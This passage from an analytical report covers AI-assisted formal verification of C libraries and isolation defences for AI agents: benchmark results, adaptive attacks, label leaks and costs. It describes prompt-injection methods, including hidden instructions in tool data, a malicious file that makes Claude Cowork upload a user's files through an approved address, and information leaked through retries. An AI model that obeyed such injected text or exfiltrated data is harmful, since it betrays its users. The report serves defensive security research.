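Since early 2025, AI has changed what companies can expect to pay for safer code. That February, Watson and colleagues wrote that it was "entirely unclear when (or even if)" automatic translation from C to Rust would succeed. By 2026, Wallach thought that translating a program was easier than showing that the translation behaves like the original. To show that, software companies need a way to establish what a program does on every possible input.

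Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. A small, trusted program called a proof checker inspects every step. Writing these proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) cites seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work unusually well because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. If the model makes something up, it wastes time, but the checker is unlikely to accept a false result.

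In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported the largest demonstration so far. They started from tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. Such a test shows only that a library did not crash on the inputs it received. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a claim that, for every input of up to 64 MB, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The model Claude then wrote proofs of these claims for the proof checker Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 tests across 123 libraries and took a few weeks.

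OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. No person will read the proofs, and none needs to if the checker is sound. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

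For old C code, this offers an alternative to both rewriting and mitigation. A company could keep its C library, prove that it has no memory errors when used in certain ways, and lose no speed. But it would have to make sure that the proof covers its own use. The guarantees apply to the functions that the tests call, in programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and phones use other processors, but a week later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the usual design for PCs and servers.

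Proofs could also help with translating old code into Rust. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published specification. A Rust replacement proved to follow the same specification would be a safe substitute for any behavior the specification covers. Most old programs have no specification, which is the difficulty Wallach raised.

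Rust's own standard library contains unsafe code, and Watson and colleagues noted that checking such code depended on human reviewers. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest to verify that library, launched with Amazon's cloud division in November 2024. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) went beyond memory safety. They used automatic tools to convert production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, a language for writing proofs, and had AI systems prove it correct.

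Specialists who welcome these results warn against reading too much into the word "verified". In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and how to model the program's surroundings. Their company sells help with this, but the point is sound. A proof that a login program never crashes doesn't show that it checks passwords. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) says that AI has made verification mainstream, but that verification alone is still little reason to trust a system. This problem affects memory safety less than most properties, because "never touch memory outside this block" means much the same in every program.

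AI has also exposed a weakness in the decay formula. Researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only after someone finds it, so code that nobody examines looks safe. *Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. If many of them were memory errors in old code, that code was more dangerous than the formula implies, and there is a stronger case for rewriting or verifying it. Researchers could use the ages of those flaws to measure how far off the formula is.

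Watson and colleagues worried that language models would produce unsafe code faster than anyone could secure it. A company that asks its coding agent for C++ will get much more of it than before. But a model doesn't need months to learn Rust, which removes one common reason for staying with C++.

### Which explanation the lags favour

A defence's drawbacks seem to explain most of the wait before its first mainstream use. Canaries, non-executable data and address randomisation, which cause almost no slowdown, reached Windows in five to seven years, part of which was spent waiting for suitable chips. Control-flow integrity, which slowed programs more and broke more of them, took nine years. Firefox included Rust code about a year after the language became stable.

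Incentives and defaults better explain what happened next. Parameterised queries were easy to use and widely available by 2004, yet SQL injection is still common. Linux distributions took years to adopt a form of address randomisation even after it added almost no overhead. Rust has been a practical choice for low-level code for a decade, but most vendors have not followed Android in adopting it. Where the safe option did become universal, it was usually because a compiler, browser or operating system applied it by default.

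Seven cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion, especially when one lag could be either nine years or seven months. Better evidence would come from tracking a single defence across many products, recording when each vendor turned it on and what drawbacks it would have had for that vendor at the time. If drawbacks are the main obstacle, most vendors should turn the defence on within a release or two of those drawbacks becoming small. If delays vary widely among vendors facing similar drawbacks, incentives are a more likely explanation.

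The verified libraries may soon provide such a test. Anthropic is publishing proofs for the programs that needed no changes, so much of the initial cost has already been paid. But each proof covers only one compiled program, so every new release needs a new proof. If distributors start shipping verified versions and renewing the proofs within two or three years, cost was probably the obstacle. If the proofs go out of date even though the tools to renew them are cheap, the technology will be a much less plausible explanation for slow adoption.

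## Whether fixed limits on agents hold against attackers

Google could compare Android's Rust code with millions of lines of C and C++ that attackers had studied for years, but isolation for AI agents has no comparable record. Most of the evidence comes from simulated inboxes and bank accounts, and from attacks that researchers wrote before the defence existed.

### What each kind guarantees

Containment guarantees that an agent can't reach anything outside its environment, provided the people who built the environment knew every route out of it. For example, Anthropic points out that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox they never enter, whether the threat is an attacker, a careless user or the model itself.

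A policy gate guarantees that no tool call runs unless the policy allows it, and Progent also guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval. These guarantees depend on a correct policy, a careful approver, and a gate that checks every action. Checking every action is difficult, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's built-in tools can bypass Progent when Progent runs as a separate proxy. Even when the gate checks a call, it doesn't monitor what the tool does next. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) warns that a tool can pass every check on its description and arguments, then read the user's credentials once it is running.

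The two main data-flow designs provide different guarantees. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity, a name borrowed from the memory defence. The agent can take only the actions in a plan it wrote from trusted information, although untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan it follows.

FIDES promises a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two versions of the agent's data that differ only in their secrets, so that an outsider can't tell them apart, written *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂. If the agent performs the same steps *g* on both, the outsider still can't tell the results apart:

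*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ ⟹ *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂)

The guarantee does not cover secrets that change which steps the agent takes. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would have meant blocking almost every tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

CaMeL and FIDES also need correct labels and a user whose request is safe to trust.

### Results on AgentDojo

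AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace with hidden instructions that serve an attacker. The table gives the main published results, with CaMeL's taken from Narisetty and colleagues and the others from each design's developers.

| Design and setting | Model | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
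| CaMeL, counting only attacks it is meant to stop | o3 | Not given | 0 |
| FIDES, policy checks off | GPT-4o | 152 | 21 |
| FIDES, policy checks on | GPT-4o | 152 | 0 |
| Progent, first policy kept throughout | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| Progent, every policy change accepted | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 0% |

These reductions are large, but the zeros depend on favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels were bound to be right for those attacks. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

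Progent's 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. Relying on GPT-4o for this makes the defence probabilistic, even though a deterministic check enforces the policies. The figure doesn't test Progent's guarantee, because the software in that setting approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The 0% in the last row does test the guarantee, but with a reviewer who reliably rejected attackers' addresses. Real users may be less careful. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, though most of those were presumably harmless.

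*Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system, offers some outside support. It reports that no attacks succeeded in the available AgentDojo domains when Progent was rerun with handwritten policies.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

Narisetty and colleagues object that researchers are judging isolation by the same kind of fixed test that made many guardrails look strong until adaptive attacks defeated them. A policy gate is probably harder to beat than a classifier, because the attacker must both fool the model and find an action that the policy permits. But a fixed set of attacks can't show how often such an action exists.

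AgentDojo is also becoming outdated. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking attacks against two current models with no defence, and none of the 20 attempts on either model succeeded. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a selection of existing attacks failed against every configuration, protected or not. Newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time against CaMeL. All the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases and a single successful attack against CaMeL. The result is encouraging for CaMeL, but one more successful attack would have doubled the rate.

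A benchmark's ordinary tasks matter as much as its attacks, because a low attack success rate means little if the agent can't do the work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They also found few cases where outside text contains an instruction the agent ought to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by making the agent ignore everything it reads after planning. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that need both abilities, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL, running on GPT-4o-mini, completed none of them.

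### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack on the language model that updates Progent's policies, since that is the part of the system an attacker might be able to manipulate. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that runs on a single graphics processor. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and ran the whole test three times.

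| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks don't test the defence, because the small model ignored the hidden instructions even without it. Excluding those tasks, the rate falls from 38.7% to 6.4%, which is still about a sixfold reduction.

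Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes made the hidden text less persuasive to the agent itself, so the lower figure may reflect a weak attack. The counts are also small. In the Slack tests, the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% works out to 13 successes and then five, each in 120 attempts.

The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which sells agent-security tools built on the same principle as Progent, so they had a reason to hope it would hold. But they call the results preliminary and say they are consistent with isolation being harder to beat but don't establish it. They didn't try an attack that uses only actions the agent is already allowed to take, which is where a policy gate should be weakest.

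### Harder tests

The best result for a fixed check under sustained attack comes from a much simpler problem, keeping a model from revealing secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked. The only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But it is much easier to specify that a reply mustn't contain a secret than which payments an assistant may make.

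Fixed limits did worst on agents that work through a command line, where a single tool can do almost anything. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted Progent's rules and CaMeL's main principle to check individual commands, and tested both on five models. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% under the Progent version. Meta-SecAlign, a guardrail trained into the model, cut successful attacks by 55% on a small model and 74% on a larger one.

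Nguyen and colleagues limit this finding to their own adaptations, which leave out most of CaMeL. The scoring may also understate how well isolation works. A language model read the record of each run and counted the agent as compromised if the hidden text had influenced its actions or decisions, so an attack could count as successful even if the harmful command was blocked. Even so, the result is a warning about general-purpose tools. A rule about a payment can specify the recipient and the amount, but writing a rule about a command requires anticipating everything the command might do.

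The results in *A2M* (2026) fall between these. It tested a defence based on FIDES, using the model GLM-4.6, and three kinds of attack still succeeded between 11% and 23% of the time. An attack meant to run up the agent's costs multiplied them by nine with the defence and by 32 without it. Like the command-line test, this one used an imitation of a published design, so the failures may come from the imitation or its policy. But most companies would also build their own version, so results from imperfect copies are relevant to them.

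### Leaks, wrong labels and misleading text

Outside researchers have since explained more of the indirect leaks that CaMeL's designers found in their own system. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL updates its labels only for the steps a program actually runs. A skipped step can also reveal a secret if the program skipped it because of that secret. The affected value then keeps its public label, so the policy allows its release.

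The software around CaMeL has another leak because it retries a failed program without tracking what the failure reveals. Whether a policy blocked an attempt is a yes-or-no answer, or one bit of information. One bit rarely matters, but enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues responded by building an agent framework whose label tracking has a computer-checked proof. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the framework resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The proof rules out the kind of tracking error found in CaMeL, but developers still have to choose the policy and label the data at its source.

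Labels can go wrong when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent delegates to specialists, using five models and 949 attack cases for each. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent had its own copy. The remaining attacks all succeeded because untrusted text had become part of one agent's request to another, which trusted it as if a user had written it. The researchers then changed the software so that agents pass such text separately, with its label attached, and no attack succeeded.

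One of the researchers helped design CaMeL and now works for an agent-security company, but the study still reports a failure of CaMeL's guarantee. The study used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even with no defence. The final result of zero successful attacks is therefore weaker evidence than the failure that led to it.

The FIDES experiments show a less obvious labelling problem. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o changed the password because of a large amount, without reading the untrusted description, and FIDES allowed this because it labelled amounts as trusted. None of AgentDojo's attacks used the amount field, but in a real account, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

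The published results also leave out most attacks that mislead without triggering a forbidden action. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, reasoning that someone who controls a hotel's listing could just change it. Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that only alter what the agent writes. These exclusions make sense in a test of limits on tool calls, but they mean that a result of 0% doesn't rule out false summaries.

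### Files that left through an approved address

Containment has failed in a commercial product, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, Claude Cowork. It runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder its user has selected. Network traffic had to pass through a proxy, a program that allowed connections only to approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work.

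Someone outside Anthropic reported that a malicious file in the folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the address was on the list. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

The failed assumption was that a safe address means a safe recipient. Anyone can open an Anthropic account, so approving the address had allowed uploads to every account there. Anthropic now advises developers to treat each approved address as permission to use every function available through it.

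To fix the problem, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy passes on a request only if it carries the credential issued to that session. The check had to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request apart from any other customer's request. A company that approves an outside file-sharing service faces the same risk, and may find it harder to fix because it doesn't control how that service identifies its customers.

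A different problem in Claude Code let code run before the user had consented to anything. Anthropic received three reports of this between mid-2025 and January 2026. In one case, a downloaded project could run its own code before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now reads a project's settings only after the user has answered.

In both products the underlying isolation technology held, and the mistakes were in newer software around it. These mistakes were easier to correct than a guardrail's. Once Anthropic found the gap in Cowork, it could close it for every request of that kind, while retraining a model only makes a bad decision less likely. Before the fix, however, the proxy would have let every such upload through.

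### A test that would settle the question

The most useful test assumes that the attacker controls the model. *Bounded Agents* does this by replacing the model's tool calls with the attacker's. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs a hostile script in place of the agent, inside a compartment enforced by the seL4 kernel. Any harm prevented is then due to the limits and not to the model's good judgement, which has inflated the results of isolation on newer models. Both tests use AgentDojo, so they measure whether the limits block a known list of goals. A stronger test would let the attacker search for the most damaging action the agent's permissions allow.

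A second part would use working models and follow the protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose. The attackers would know the policy and could target the model, the labels, the people who approve requests and the indirect leaks. The same attackers, with the same budget, should also attack systems that use the best guardrails alone and systems that combine guardrails with isolation.

Ordinary developers should write the policies and labels before they see any attacks, because the designers wrote them in most existing tests. The tasks should be new, and some should require the agent to change its plan or act on an outsider's instruction. Testers should count the money moved, files lost and secrets revealed, count misleading text separately, and report how many tasks the agent finished.

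To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack attempt in 1,000 succeeds, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success. Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent, so the attempts would have to span many different tasks.

If isolation kept losses near zero under these conditions while guardrails did not, advocates of isolation would have the evidence they now lack. If it did so only with policies its designers wrote, the enforcement would be sound, but most companies couldn't yet rely on it. If attackers regularly did serious damage using only permitted actions, developers would have to give agents fewer permissions, however well the software enforced them.

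## What isolation costs in money, finished tasks and developer effort

A company that isolates its agents may pay for more computing, get fewer finished tasks, and need staff to write and maintain rules. Data-flow isolation usually costs the most to run. Policy gates cost less, at least when the rules suit the work. Containment adds little cost per task, but it can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor.

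### Running CaMeL and FIDES

According to the CaMeL paper, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The difference is about one-twelfth of the tasks the undefended agent finished. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Because AI companies charge by the token, this nearly triples the bill.

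Isolation can increase the wait by much more than it increases the bill. *ToolFence* (2026) timed CaMeL on 200 AgentDojo cases with the model Qwen3-max. The average case took 81.7 seconds, about 13 times as long as the 6.3 seconds without a defence. The paper attributes this to CaMeL's repeated model calls as it generates its program. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured average times of 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3. Both papers present rival defences, which look better if CaMeL is slow, but the average wait was more than a minute with all three models. A delay that long would matter a great deal to someone waiting for a reply, but not for a batch of invoices that runs overnight.

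FIDES initially caused a larger drop in task completion. In its designers' tests with GPT-4o, completion fell from 75% to 59% on office tasks and from 99% to 53% on banking tasks. FIDES is designed to block many of the banking tasks, which explains some of the drop.

### Approvals are a cost too

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like these make the undefended agent look better than it is. Few companies would let such an agent send money or email unsupervised. They would have a person approve each consequential action, and the completion rate doesn't count that person's time.

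The researchers, several of whom helped design FIDES, therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with a limited number of approvals:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals each) ÷ (all tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. At *k* = 0, the agent has to do everything alone. With no limit on *k*, the formula gives the ordinary completion rate.

Prudentia is an agent built on top of FIDES. FIDES doesn't give its planner the security rules, so the planner may open an untrusted email unnecessarily, and its later actions then require approval. Prudentia gives its planner the rules and requires it to explain why it needs untrusted data before opening it. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for an email once, so if a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten.

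The table gives the results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-5.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| The same agent with labels and policy checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

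Without human approval, Prudentia completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent did with a person approving every consequential action. With the older GPT-4o, however, FIDES completed 56% of tasks and Prudentia 61%, even with unlimited approvals, while the ordinary agent completed 72%. GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that stand in for hidden text. Weak models therefore caused much of the loss that researchers measured in 2025, and newer models have reduced it.

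Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person approving actions never makes a mistake. This assumption favors Prudentia, because vouching for a whole email is riskier than approving one action. If the user overlooks hidden text in the email, Prudentia will treat that text as trusted.

Prudentia also uses many more tokens. With GPT-4o, an agent with only labels and policy checks cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents per task, depending on the application. FIDES cost 1.5 to 3.3 cents, and Prudentia 3.9 to 6.3 cents. That is an increase of four to ten times, but the largest difference is about five cents per task. At $36 an hour, five cents pays for five seconds of an employee's time, which is probably less than it takes to read an approval request properly.

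### Agents that use a browser

Browsers are harder to isolate because the same click tool might follow a link or delete an account, and a single page can mix a shop's own text with reviews by strangers. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the FIDES approach to browsers by hiding untrusted and private parts of a page behind variables. If untrusted text might have influenced a click on a site where the user could have an account, SPIDES asks for approval before clicking.

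The researchers built 28 linked websites and gave five recent models 56 harmless tasks, approving every request.

| Model | Completed without a defence | Completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 gained partly because SPIDES happened to hide login details and phishing messages from the main model. Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some responses when the model saw such material. The other results suggest a loss of up to 11 percentage points.

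SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated price of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model. It also averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven tasks it completed on AgentDojo, where each tool has a single purpose. SPIDES can't predict what a click will do, so it has to treat every click on a trusted site as potentially important.

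### When a policy gate pays for itself

Checking a tool call against a written rule takes almost no time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a gate that applies rules written in advance in Datalog, a logic language. FORGE's median decision time was less than a millisecond.

FORGE even improved results in customer service. In a simulated airline, three models completed an average of 74.7% of tasks without FORGE and 81.5% with it. In a simulated shop, the average rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. Tasks took less than 7% longer on average and cost less than 4% more. When an agent tried to cancel a booking that didn't qualify, FORGE blocked the call and gave the reason, so the agent could correct itself. FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the airline's 150 task-model pairs. Success in those pairs rose by 31 percentage points, which accounts for almost all of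 the airline's gain.

These tests favour a gate because an agent passes only if it follows the company's rules, which the gate enforces. But many real jobs also require following company rules. An airline, for example, already has a refund policy and pays for mistakes in applying it.

The same software cut task completion from 83.7% to 62.5% on AgentDojo, where users make a much wider range of requests. A gate is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the company wrote its rules before it had an agent.

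Progent has a language model write rules for each task instead of requiring them in advance, so how much it hinders the agent depends on how well the model writes them. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it under attack, average task completion fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. Completion barely fell on banking tasks, but it dropped from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack tasks and from 56.3% to 28.5% on office tasks.

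In this test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Progent's designers used GPT-4o for both jobs and found little loss, so the fall in the independent test probably reflects bad policies more than the effect of checking calls. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which compares Progent with a competing defence, found that an agent using Progent took only 1.2 times as long as an undefended one. Settings may explain part of the gap, since revising the policy during a task takes many more model calls than keeping the first one. A company would have to measure the effects with its own model and settings.

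Other gates save money by calling a model only when the rules don't settle a case. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent. *Kairos* (2026) reports 17.7% more tokens in normal use and 33.6% more under attack, when more actions need a model's judgement. *TraceGrant* (2026), which checks actions against a contract for each task, reports 1.32 times the delay and 1.37 times the tokens on AgentDojo. These figures all come from the designs' own developers, but they are far below CaMeL's.

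### Why Anthropic uses three different boundaries

Containment needs no extra model calls, so its drawbacks are elsewhere in the product. Anthropic has described these in unusual detail for its chat service claude.ai, its programming agent Claude Code and its office agent Claude Cowork.

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask its users before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic noticed within weeks that they were paying less attention as the requests piled up, a problem called approval fatigue. Experienced users let Claude Code skip these requests about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often.

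Anthropic then added a sandbox built on features of macOS and Linux. It lets Claude Code read and change files within the project folder without asking, but blocks network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, because commands that can't change anything outside the project or contact the internet don't need approval. This is good evidence that isolation can save work, though it doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

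The right boundary depends on what the agent needs to reach and whether its user can judge a risky command. On claude.ai, Anthropic runs the agent's code in a temporary container on its own servers instead of on the user's computer, and deletes the files when the session ends. The user has nothing to approve, but the agent can't work directly on the user's files.

A programming agent would be of little use under those limits, because it needs the developer's files and tools. Developers can usually tell what a command will do by reading it, so Anthropic combined a light sandbox with requests for approval.

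Claude Cowork also needs the user's files, but an office worker may have no idea what this request means:

```
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

The command deletes every temporary file in the current folder and its subfolders. Anthropic decided not to ask office workers to judge such commands. Instead, it ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, and no program outside the machine could grant an exception.

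This stronger boundary caused practical problems. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside the machine so that the agent could still respond and help fix the fault. It also moved out the programs that connect Cowork to other software on the computer. These had been hard to audit inside the machine and could break when it was updated, and some needed access to local databases. Anthropic says moving the main program had little effect on security, because the machine still confines any code the agent runs. But both changes loosened the boundary to make the product work better.

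The virtual machine also kept out the software that companies use to monitor their computers for attacks. Administrators can export a log of Cowork's activity afterwards, but the log doesn't provide live monitoring. A security team could reasonably object to isolation that stops it from seeing what an agent is doing.

Cowork has since moved closer to the claude.ai design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run by default in temporary sandboxes on Anthropic's servers, and local sessions remain only for existing desktop deployments. Cloud sessions don't require the customer's computer to start a virtual machine, but Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens, and the customer's monitoring software still can't monitor activity inside the session.

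### Who writes the rules and who rebuilds the agent

The table shows, for each design, how much of an existing agent a company would have to change and who supplies the rules.

| Design | Change to an existing agent | Who supplies the rules or labels |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Rewrite it | The organisation writes policies |
| FIDES | Replace its planner | Developers label tool results and write policies |
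| SPIDES | Run it through modified browser software | Website operators label pages; users list the sites they trust |
| Progent | None, when it runs as a proxy | A language model writes policies; someone may approve changes |
| FORGE | Add monitoring around its tools and messages | Someone translates written rules into Datalog |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | Run the agent, or just its code, inside | The vendor sets defaults; administrators adjust folders and network access |

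Retrofitting an agent can reduce the number of tasks it finishes by more than rebuilding it would. Narisetty and colleagues consider the retrofit problem solved, at least in prototypes, because Progent and FORGE both work with unmodified agents, but that solves only the installation problem.

FORGE's AgentDojo test shows why. Task completion fell to 33.2% when FORGE enforced FIDES's main rule, which blocks consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted text. FIDES itself avoids much of this loss because it hides untrusted text from its planner unless the planner requests it. An ordinary agent reads everything, so a gate around it has to block far more of its later actions. FORGE reached 62.5% only with a different rule, which checks whether the user asked for each action and where the action's details came from.

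Writing such rules takes care. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit of the policies for 24 tool actions, which had 149 fields to classify. The researchers, who were specialists checking their own system, wrote 141 tests for them. The first audit found 18 faults, nine of them serious, such as missing limits on where data could go. A company with 500 similar tools would have about 3,100 fields and would need to check them again whenever a tool changed.

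SPIDES leaves much of this work to website operators, who may never use the agent. Zverev and colleagues compare its labels to the accessibility information that many websites already provide for screen readers, and expect most operators to manage them easily. Even so, websites and browser makers each have little reason to adopt the labels until the other does. CHERI's promoters face the same deadlock between hardware and software companies.

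### What Rust did for Android's developers

Google's experience with Rust suggests that a safer design can also reduce work. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes to Android needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers undid Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Undoing a change can hold up other teams and lead to a formal investigation.

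Vander Stoep tried to make the comparison fair by grouping changes by size and counting only those made by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But teams chose which code to write in Rust, and a new component is often easier to change than an old one. That could explain a 25% difference in review time, but is less likely to explain a fourfold difference in how often changes had to be undone.

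The benefit also took time to appear. Google announced Rust support for Android in 2021, and Rust's advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep suggests this was because the team had become more experienced. A company that measured the results after a year of using Rust might have concluded that it saved no time.

### Whether easier work makes a safer design spread

The easier development seen in the Android results may have helped Rust spread at Google, but it can't have been the main reason for the original decision to adopt it. Google chose Rust for security, and Vander Stoep calls its effect on development "the biggest surprise". The benefit could still have encouraged later use, since Google's engineers were already saying in a 2022 survey that Rust was easier to review.

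Convenience helped Java spread, but it helped parameterised queries much less. One difference is that programmers saw Java's convenience every day, whereas a developer whose website already worked would hardly have noticed any benefit from changing its queries. A narrower and more plausible claim is that a safer design spreads when the people who have to adopt it quickly notice that it saves them work.

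If that version is right, sandboxes for programming agents should spread quickly, because a developer who turns one on sees fewer approval requests the same day. Data-flow isolation should spread more slowly, because it saves approvals only for companies that would otherwise insist on them. A company that already lets its agent send email unsupervised would get a slower agent and a larger bill, with no time saved.

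Guardrails can offer the same convenience. Claude Code's auto mode also spares users from approval requests, without requiring anyone to write a policy. If convenience drives adoption, users could just as easily choose guardrails, even though their guarantees are weaker.

Better measurements would help settle this. For each kind of agent, researchers could report the full cost of a completed task:

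*C* = (*m* + *a* × *h* + *F*/*N*) ÷ *s*

Here *m* is the average model bill for an attempt, *a* is the number of approvals it needs, and *h* is the cost of a person's time for each approval. *F* is the yearly cost of writing and maintaining the rules, *N* is the number of attempts in a year, and *s* is the share that succeed. Published tests cover *m*, *a* and *s* fairly well but provide much less data on *h* and *F*. The rules could easily be the largest cost. If they cost $20,000 a year, they add $2 to each of 10,000 attempts but only two cents to each of a million. A small company could therefore be right to reject a design that saves money for a large one.

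The tests should use current models and include someone who can answer the agent's questions. Li and colleagues found that agents often stop to ask for confirmation when a task takes an unexpected turn, which lowers their scores if nobody replies. Researchers should also compare isolation with a classifier that approves actions automatically, since many companies will choose between the two.

Testing why people adopt a design requires a different experiment. The maker of a programming agent could offer the same sandbox, with the same limits on files and network access, to two randomly chosen groups of users. The sandbox would remove most approval requests for one group, as Anthropic's does, and leave them in place for the other. If far more people in the first group still had the sandbox on after three months, convenience would be the likely reason. A third group could start with the sandbox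 already on and the approval requests still in place. If nearly everyone in that group left it on, the default setting would matter more than any work the sandbox saved.

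## Whether security incidents speed adoption

Many people in computer security expect a safer design to spread only after a disaster. The two explanations for late adoption imply that a disaster isn't enough by itself. Under one, vendors must also bear the losses, and under the other, a usable design must be ready. Both are compatible with a narrower hypothesis, that incidents mainly speed up the adoption of remedies that already exist and are easy to turn on.

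### Four disasters caused by memory errors

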